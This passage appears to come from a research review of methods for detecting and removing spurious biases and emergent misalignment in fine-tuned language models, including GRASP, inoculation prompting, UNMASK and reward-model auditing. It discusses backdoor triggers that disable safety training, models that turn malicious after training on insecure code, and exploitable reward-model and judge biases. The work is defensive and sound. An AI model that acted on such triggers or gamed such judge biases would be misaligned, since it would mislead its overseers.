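$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the pattern the update adds to the output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between them. If $\sigma_1$ is 3 and the input contains two units of $v_1$, the first term adds six units of $u_1$. For example, $v_1$ might correspond to a request for help and $u_1$ might make the reply more hostile, though real directions may not have such clear meanings.

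Earlier work suggests that the strongest directions often correspond to what a fine-tune has taught the model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied models with a hidden trigger that switches off their safety training. By checking how closely a model's internal activations matched the strongest directions, they flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with the trigger, with fewer than 1% false alarms. But they tracked 20 directions per matrix, whereas GRASP normally uses only the first. In one model they examined in detail, the twelfth direction of one matrix clearly separated prompts with the trigger from those without.

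### Blocking a direction

GRASP has three stages. The first is an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. The second takes the first pair of directions, $u_l$ and $v_l$, from each updated matrix $l$ and discards everything else. The third starts again from the original model and trains on the same data, but removes part of the gradient $g_l$ at every step:

$$g_l \leftarrow g_l - (u_l^\top g_l\, v_l)\, u_l v_l^\top$$

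In a matrix with two rows and two columns, suppose that $u_l$ and $v_l$ both point along the first coordinate. The projection then changes only the top left entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new model can still learn to respond to $v_l$ in other ways, or to produce $u_l$ in response to other patterns. Only the link from $v_l$ to $u_l$ stays as strong as it was in the original model.

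Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by removing an unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the pretrained model may need the concept for the task. For instance, a model that checks code for vulnerabilities must represent what an attacker might do. CAFT also requires someone to identify the concept. Schreiber and Goldstein describe this as training a tool to split each model's activations into features, then having people interpret the features.

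The model GRASP discards is a biased auxiliary model, since it learns the bias and is used only to locate it. GRASP uses this model's weights, whereas LfF and JTT use an auxiliary model's losses or errors, so GRASP needs neither a single right answer to each request nor any bias-conflicting examples. Its auxiliary and main models also have the same architecture and starting point, which avoids the mismatch that Amirkhani and Pilehvar found between weak and main models. However, GRASP requires at least one extra round of training, and it can't find a bias that was already in the pretrained model, because $\Delta W$ contains only what fine-tuning changed.

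### Why the first direction should be the bias

The method relies on a theorem with three assumptions. It splits each training example's gradient into a bias part and a task part, $g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$.

The first assumption is that the bias is coherent. Every example pushes it along the same pair of directions, and only the strength $\alpha_i$ varies:

$$g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top$$

The second is that the task is complex. Its average gradient, $\mu_T$, is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, and the variation between examples averages out. Insecure code, for example, includes memory errors, passwords written into the program and openings for database attacks, and each may require a different change to the weights.

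The third is that the bias is surprising. A larger surprise produces a larger gradient, so the bias's average strength $\bar\alpha_S$ is much larger than the overall size of the task's average gradient, $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can already write code but has no basis for predicting malice behind it.

If all three hold, the first singular vectors of $\Delta W$ are close to the directions of the bias:

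$$|u_1^\top u_S|\;|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{r_T}} - \text{noise}, \qquad \rho = \lVert\mu_T\rVert_F \,/\, \bar\alpha_S$$

The left side measures agreement and is 1 when the two directions match exactly. On the right, $\rho$ is the ratio of the task's strength to the bias's strength. The noise comes from variation between examples and shrinks as the dataset grows.

Suppose the bias has strength 1 and the task 0.2, spread over 25 directions. Each task direction then has strength $0.2/\sqrt{25} = 0.04$. In the total update, the bias direction has a strength of at least $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$, because the task can cancel at most 0.04 of it. The first singular direction is the strongest, so its strength is also at least 0.96. The task can supply at most 0.04 of that, so the bias must supply the other 0.92. Ignoring noise, the agreement is therefore at least 0.92. The guarantee weakens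 quickly if the task is simpler or stronger:

| Task-to-bias ratio | 1 task direction | 4 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | none | none | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | none | none | none | 0.50 |

Lin and colleagues proved that training data alone can't identify a spurious feature, so a method needs a further assumption. GRASP assumes that the bias changes the weights more strongly and more uniformly than the task does, while LfF assumes that the bias is easier to learn.

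The measured weight updates only partly support this argument. In the medical experiment described below, the first singular value was on average 2.3 times the second, and in the political one 2.8 times. If we take the first value as the strength of the bias and the second as the strength of the strongest task direction, the theorem guarantees an agreement of only about 0.13 in the medical experiment and 0.29 in the political one, though the true agreement could be much higher. The theorem also treats the update as a simple sum of gradients, although gradients change as a model learns.

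Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models throughout training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. This raises another doubt, because if malice produced much larger gradients than the task, one might expect it to show up first. It isn't a direct contradiction, since the weights could move towards malice early and affect the answers only after passing some threshold.

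### Results on insecure code

For the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, on the insecure-code data. They asked it the original study's eight questions, 100 times each. The task score is the share of 1,000 new programming prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code. Before fine-tuning, it was 39.9%.

They counted misaligned answers in two ways. One count leaves out incoherent answers and the other does not. The labelled methods in the table need someone, or a judge model, to identify the unwanted concept first:

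| Method | Labels | Misaligned, coherent only | Misaligned, broader count | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | yes | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | yes | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Blocked gradient, labelled direction, 1 pass | yes | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Blocked gradient, labelled direction, 2 passes | yes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
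| GRASP, 2 passes | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three passes through the data, GRASP had removed all the measured misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance. The large drop from 59.1% on the broader count exaggerates the benefit, because most of the answers in that 59.1% don't count as misaligned once incoherent ones are excluded. The broader count also doesn't filter out answers written as code.

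The fourth and fifth rows use the same projection as GRASP but a different direction, the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. With this direction, misalignment came back during the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model encoded the persona in other directions. GRASP's results didn't get worse with more training, but it needed three passes to come close to the task score that the labelled direction reached in two.

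The preserved task score is the best evidence that GRASP found the right direction. If the first direction had mainly encoded how to write insecure code, blocking it should have damaged that ability. Blocking the second direction or a random one as a control would have strengthened this evidence, but the paper reports neither control.

### Medical advice and political drift

The second experiment fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. The aim was to keep this narrow behaviour while preventing misalignment on other topics. To measure performance on the task, a judge model scored from 0 to 5 how closely answers to new medical questions followed the style of the training data. The quality of the advice would not be a suitable measure, because the training data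 teaches bad advice.

This experiment has no labelled baseline. The two alternatives use GRASP's own directions but remove them from the model's activations, either during fine-tuning or only when the model answers:

| Method | Misaligned, coherent only | Medical style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Activations changed during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Activations changed when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 |
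| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced the number of misaligned answers by a factor of five, but only from about 22 out of 800 (2.7%) to 4 (0.5%). Changing the activations during fine-tuning left about 10 misaligned answers and scored higher than GRASP on medical style, so GRASP isn't clearly better than that method. Changing the activations while the model was answering made it refuse 65 of the 800 questions, compared with 10 for GRASP.

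The third experiment used text that people had written. From a collection of Reddit posts about personal finance, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues selected 2,385 that leaned to the right politically and 1,022 neutral ones. They fine-tuned the same small model on them and had it complete 600 prompts on topics such as immigration and gun control. A judge model scored right-leaning text 1, left-leaning text 0 and everything else 0.5. It also rated the substance of the model's financial advice from 0 to 5:

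| Method | Political score | Change from original | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.336 | – | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Activations changed during fine-tuning | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Activations changed when answering | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP more than halved the political drift, and the GRASP model gave better advice than the other fine-tuned models. But all the fine-tuned models gave worse advice than the original, so training on these posts damaged the ability it was supposed to improve. GRASP prevented about a quarter of that damage.

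### When the first direction is the task

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where they thought their assumptions were plausible. They also knew each bias beforehand and, in the political case, created it by leaving out left-leaning posts. The experiments therefore don't show how often the first direction is spurious in ordinary instruction data.

The largest change in the weights can easily be something other than a bias. If someone fine-tunes a model to answer every question in French, the switch to French is coherent and surprising, so it probably dominates the weight update. GRASP would then block what the person wants the model to learn.

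A dataset from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty more clearly. Every answer to its school mathematics problems is rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and either trait could be the unwanted one. The weights may show that the model has learned both, but not which one to keep.

The theorem's guarantee holds only when a bias is surprising. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because otherwise there is no claim that the method has found a spurious feature. But the algorithm still takes the first direction from every matrix and blocks it. They suggest checking for a large gap between the singular values that recurs across many matrices, and their theory extends to biases with several directions. A gap shows that a few directions dominate, but that would also be true of the French example. They did not test GRASP on data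 without a known bias, such as the educational version of the insecure code.

A person has to inspect the directions and decide whether they are spurious. This is harder than reading the sentences GPT-4 writes for CAL, because a direction is a list of thousands of numbers. Other tools could help describe the directions. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning, then lists the tokens that most often have the largest changes. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) splits the gradients from a dataset into components, each shared by a group of documents. A person would still have to decide which tokens or components reflect a bias.

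### Remedies for a known misalignment

When people already know what to test for, they can use simpler remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein stop training before misalignment appears. In five of the seven runs where it did appear, the last safe version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task. This method requires no changes to the data or the loss, but choosing the stopping point requires a test for misalignment, which nobody would have had a reason to run before the insecure-code experiment.

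Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, use auxiliary models in a way that is closer to LfF. They deliberately make several models misaligned, using datasets other than the one they want to defend against. They then score each example $d$ in a general instruction dataset by how much harder the misaligned models find it than an aligned model does:

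$$s_d = \frac{\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the average loss per token, $\bar{\mathcal L}_{\text{mis}}$ is its average over the misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. An answer with a loss of 1.8 under the misaligned models and 1.2 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. Kaczér and colleagues mixed the highest-scoring examples into the fine-tuning data, and this gave the best overall results of the defences they compared.

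High-scoring examples aren't always useful. Many of the top examples were refusals of harmful requests, and adding them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. Researchers can use the method without knowing exactly what the new dataset contains, but they do need to know that the danger is misalignment. The auxiliary models wouldn't detect a political slant, for example.

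### Asking for the bias during training

Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompting also starts from a known trait. It adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. After training on the capitalised Spanish answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered in English but still often used capitals. After training with an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

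Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This is also GRASP's third assumption, and it could explain the result of the educational control. When a user asks for insecure code in order to teach, the request already explains the vulnerabilities, so the model can learn to produce them without becoming malicious.

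The instruction has to describe the trait. For the insecure-code data, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that left out the error did not. The description can be broad, but someone still has to suspect malice before writing a prompt like "You are a malicious, evil assistant". That prompt worked on three datasets, including one that contains only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

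*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The method's main weakness is that the trait remains in the model, and a similar prompt can bring it out again.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found that the trait can also appear under unrelated prompts, and that the model may learn less of the behaviour people want. Their version adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The remaining examples, 5% of the data in the main experiments, appear more often than before and with a variety of ordinary prompts. Across six combinations of model and traits, this suppressed the unwanted trait better than the original method and preserved more of the wanted one. But it requires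 more knowledge of the bias, because someone must name the trait and also find examples without it. When the clean set included examples with the trait, the unwanted behaviour became more common.

Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token, which they remove before anyone uses the model, so users can't type it. They tested this on models trained to give dangerous advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English description of the trait, 32% of a Qwen model's answers were misaligned with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, compared with 0.1% with the token. In other tests, the token didn't prevent flattery or harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the behaviour it was supposed to keep.

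With the token, researchers don't have to put the trait into words, but they still have to know what it is. Tan and colleagues had found that meaningless prompts did little, so Africa and Holmes first teach the model what the token means. They do this with about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same requests, one with the unwanted trait and one without. Making those pairs takes more knowledge of the trait than writing a one-sentence prompt.

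## Language models that propose biases and test them

GRASP produces directions in a model's weights, which a person must then interpret. Another approach produces descriptions in words and does not train a biased model. A language model reads examples and describes patterns that might be spurious. A test then checks each description, because a language model can produce a plausible description for almost any set of examples.

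### From a description to a correlation

*UNMASK* draws 5,000 examples from MNLI, with equal numbers for each label, and shows them to GPT-4o in batches of 40 without the labels. For each batch, GPT-4o suggests up to five surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. Each suggestion includes a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.

One suggested pattern is a contrast between extreme words, such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. Its code returns true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Code is more reliable than asking a language model whether a pattern is present. In a test, the best of three models agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% of the time for patterns that combine several conditions.

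The code may not match its description, so another model, Qwen3-32B, checks it on the original batch, and GPT-4o rewrites it if necessary. Some mismatches remain. For example, the code for "contradictory absolute terms" returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", whether or not the sentences contradict each other.

UNMASK then looks for correlations with the labels in 70% of the examples and checks them on the other 30%. It measures them with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent. The counts below are estimates from the percentages in the paper:

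| Pattern | Present: contradictions | Present: other labels | Absent: contradictions | Absent: other labels | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in hypothesis | 158 | 140 | 342 | 860 | 2.8 |
| Contrasting extreme words | 5 | 1 | 495 | 999 | 10.1 |

The contrasting words have the highest odds ratio of all the selected patterns, but only about six held-out examples contain them.

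### Editing the pattern out

A correlation in the data doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. To test whether it does, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. In one MNLI example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis is that this is false because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deletes "all" from elsewhere in the premise and changes the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the original label.

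If $x$ is the original example, $x'$ the edited one and $y_k$ the label that the pattern predicts, the effect on the classifier is

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x)$$

UNMASK concludes that a classifier relies on the pattern if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns it tested on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining:

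| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average change, BERT | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
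| Contrasting extreme words | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

BERT may rely on the contrast in the last row, although *UNMASK* treats that row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't mean a classifier uses the pattern. The average change is almost the same as for negation words, which passed the test with 421 edited examples, while the contrast had only 27. *UNMASK* estimates that a test with so few examples would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time.

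The edits also make it hard to separate the effects of related patterns. The temple edit removed four patterns at once, including the negation word, so the fourth row may show only that BERT relies on negation. The paper acknowledges that the measured change is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

Some edits could hide a bias. For example, the code counts a negation as removed even if the edited text contains "cannot", because that word isn't on its list of negation words. Other edits could make an unbiased classifier look biased by changing the correct answer. A reviewer who checked 50 edited inference examples found five where the answer had arguably changed, for instance where "never" had become "rarely". If an unbiased classifier's confidence in the original answer fell from 100% to zero on those five, the average change across all 50 would be −10 points, well past the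 threshold. The five cases were borderline, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

A check on film reviews suggests that editing alone doesn't usually change a classifier's predictions much. UNMASK found that words such as "superb" and "worst" strongly predicted the labels in two review datasets. When GPT-4o removed these words but kept the reviewer's opinion, BERT could still recognise that opinion. Its probabilities changed by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns passed the test.

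### How many suggestions survive

The same procedure on CivilComments began with more suggestions:

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions from GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| After merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| With working code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging patterns found in the same examples | 172 | 223 |
| Selected after the correlation tests | 10 | 10 |
| BERT relies on them | 9 | 10 |
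| RoBERTa relies on them | 6 | 10 |

The number drops to ten partly by design, because UNMASK keeps only the ten highest-scoring patterns. On CivilComments, six of the ten contain words for demographic identities. They cover six of the eight identities that people had annotated in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female".

Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on CivilComments, lowering BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern is probably not spurious, although BERT may depend too much on these words.

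### Using the patterns to reduce the bias

The code can sort all the training data into groups that replace human group labels. On CivilComments, UNMASK used these groups to retrain only the last layer of each classifier on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that retrained the last layer with human group labels reported 70.1%.

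A simpler search achieves part of this gain. BERT reached 64.8% with the ten single words most associated with the labels, 68.2% with words chosen by UNMASK's statistical filter, and 65.1% with GPT-4o's suggestions without the filter. With a product of experts, however, the single words outperformed UNMASK's patterns, 69.3% to 66.0%.

Retraining the last layer didn't help on MNLI, where the product of experts worked better. Adding extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by only about another point, to 65.0%. With RoBERTa, the weighted version raised accuracy from 74.5% to 78.6%. JTT, which relies on a first model's errors, reached 58.2% with BERT but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 72.5%. JTT also trains the main model differently, so the gap between the two methods can't be attributed only to how each finds the bias.

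### Testing judges of free text

Code can count words or bullet points, but it can't detect a confident tone. It can also flag behaviour the task calls for as a bias. When UNMASK searched answer pairs about safety, the strongest pattern was refusing a request for personal information, with an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the refusal. Refusing may well be the right answer to such a request. UNMASK did not run an editing test on these data.

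*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better. It describes these biases in words, without code. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, starts with seven known biases and rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of them. The judge then chooses an answer and explains its choice. When it chooses the worse answer, it must explain its reasoning further, and Qwen uses these explanations to name new biases. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat a source's exact wording.

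To test a suspected bias, Qwen writes it into the worse answers of JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The bias $b$ counts as real if the judge's error rate rises:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\tilde D_b) > \mathrm{Err}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the original set and $\tilde D_b$ is the rewritten one. The number of biases that passed ranged from 14 to 48 across seven judges. Rewriting answers to show these biases raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

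This is a weaker test than UNMASK's because any increase counts. A rewrite that changed some verdicts at random would pass about half the time. The average of 6.9 points includes only the biases that passed, so it would be above zero even if all the changes were random.

Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was that a rewrite might accidentally correct the worse answer, but the share of pairs with matching final answers rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. The second was that the rewritten answers were longer. On another dataset, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% when the answers were cut to roughly their original length. Mistral's rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause, because answers rewritten only to be longer produced error rates below the original after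 the same cut. But the cut also removed most of the increase from the biased rewrites, either because length caused it or because the cut removed the biased text. Rewriting the answers without adding a bias would have been a useful control.

Lai and colleagues also trained two judges on preference pairs whose worse answers displayed the biases. One judge, Mistral, then had an error rate of 13.3% on a general test. Its error rate was 14.3% without this training and 20.6% after training on the unmodified pairs, so the main benefit was avoiding the harm done by the original data.

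### Testing reward models in both directions

*RewardExplainer* uses a stricter test for reward models. It takes two answers that a reward model has scored and has another language model, the explainer, suggest a trait that could account for the difference. A third model adds the trait to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. If $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the two answers, the trait $m$ passes only if both scores move as predicted:

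$$r(x, y^L_{+m}) > r(x, y^L) \quad \text{and} \quad r(x, y^H_{-m}) < r(x, y^H)$$

Suppose the explainer proposes that the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording. If any rewrite of an answer raises its score, adding confident wording will raise it, but so will removing confident wording. Testing both changes would therefore reject the explanation.

The results of these tests also serve as training data for the explainer. It learns to prefer explanations that passed over explanations that failed. The table gives the share that passed on new pairs, using an explainer with 4 billion parameters:

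| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before this training | Explainer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

If each score moved up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass. More than half fail even after training, so a plausible explanation is often wrong about what the reward model responds to.

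Passing the test shows that a trait affects the score, but the trait may be one that should affect it. The explainer found that RM-Mistral-7B gave higher scores to direct answers and to solutions in clear steps, which are often good qualities. Another language model helped pick out the traits that seemed unrelated to quality, including padding, polished language, restating the user's question and precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty.

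To reduce these preferences, *RewardExplainer* trains the reward model on pairs in which the traits have been added to the rejected answer, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. RM-Mistral's accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 76.2%, so less than a third of the improvement came from targeting the traits. Accuracy on a general test fell from 63.5% to 62.2%.

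### What each approach can miss

*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) presents a way to find an image classifier's biases without any labelled data. A language model receives only a description of the classifier's task and suggests what might bias it. The model also writes captions, which a search system uses to find test images. The score for each suspected condition is the classifier's accuracy under that condition minus its average accuracy under the alternatives. If a classifier recognises 90% of lighthouses by day, 75% in fog and 60% at night, the score for night is 60 − 82.5 = −22.5 points.

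Using a language model to propose biases can reveal some that the training data alone would not expose. If a dataset contains no images of lighthouses at night, an auxiliary model can't make errors on them, but a language model can still suggest the problem. In medical imaging, it might suggest the type of hospital or scanner as a source of bias, though testing that would require more than searching the images for visible features.

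The language model can also miss patterns that only the data would reveal, or propose biases that make no sense. *Classifier-to-Bias* reports that its language model proposed "age" as a bias in recognising young people and the absence of a lighthouse as a bias in recognising lighthouses. Both naturally affect the classifier's answers, so they received high scores. In addition, fewer than half of the images that the search system found showed both the right object and the right condition.

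On CelebA, the method found 22.7% of the known biases under the most lenient matching rule, while B2T, which looks for keywords in a classifier's errors, found 8.5%. The method missed most of the known biases even though gender and hair colour are easy to name. Guimard and colleagues consider language-model proposals and error analysis complementary, because errors can reveal only the biases that the available data and annotations expose.

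A biased auxiliary model can learn a pattern that nobody can describe, such as a combination of small differences in style. However, the pattern must be easy to learn, and the model doesn't produce a description of it. UNMASK's proposer can suggest rare or complicated patterns, but only ones it can express in words and a short line of code. According to the paper, this requirement excludes topic, style and features that depend on meaning.

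A language model may also share the bias it is supposed to find. If Qwen3-32B, which checks UNMASK's edits, relies on shared words to recognise entailment, it would wrongly reject some edits that remove those words but preserve the entailment. The remaining edits would be those that best fit its own bias. UNMASK uses models from two families to reduce this risk, but models from different companies can still have the same bias.

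Lai and colleagues argue that the biases they found don't come from the proposer, because a stronger proposer found more of them. With GPT-OSS-120B as the proposer, 19 biases passed testing for Llama, compared with nine for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The list therefore depends on which model writes it, but comparing the two proposers can't reveal a bias that both share with the judge. CAL relies less on guesses because it uses GPT-4 only to name what a model's errors have in common, though GPT-4 could still miss a bias it shares with that model.
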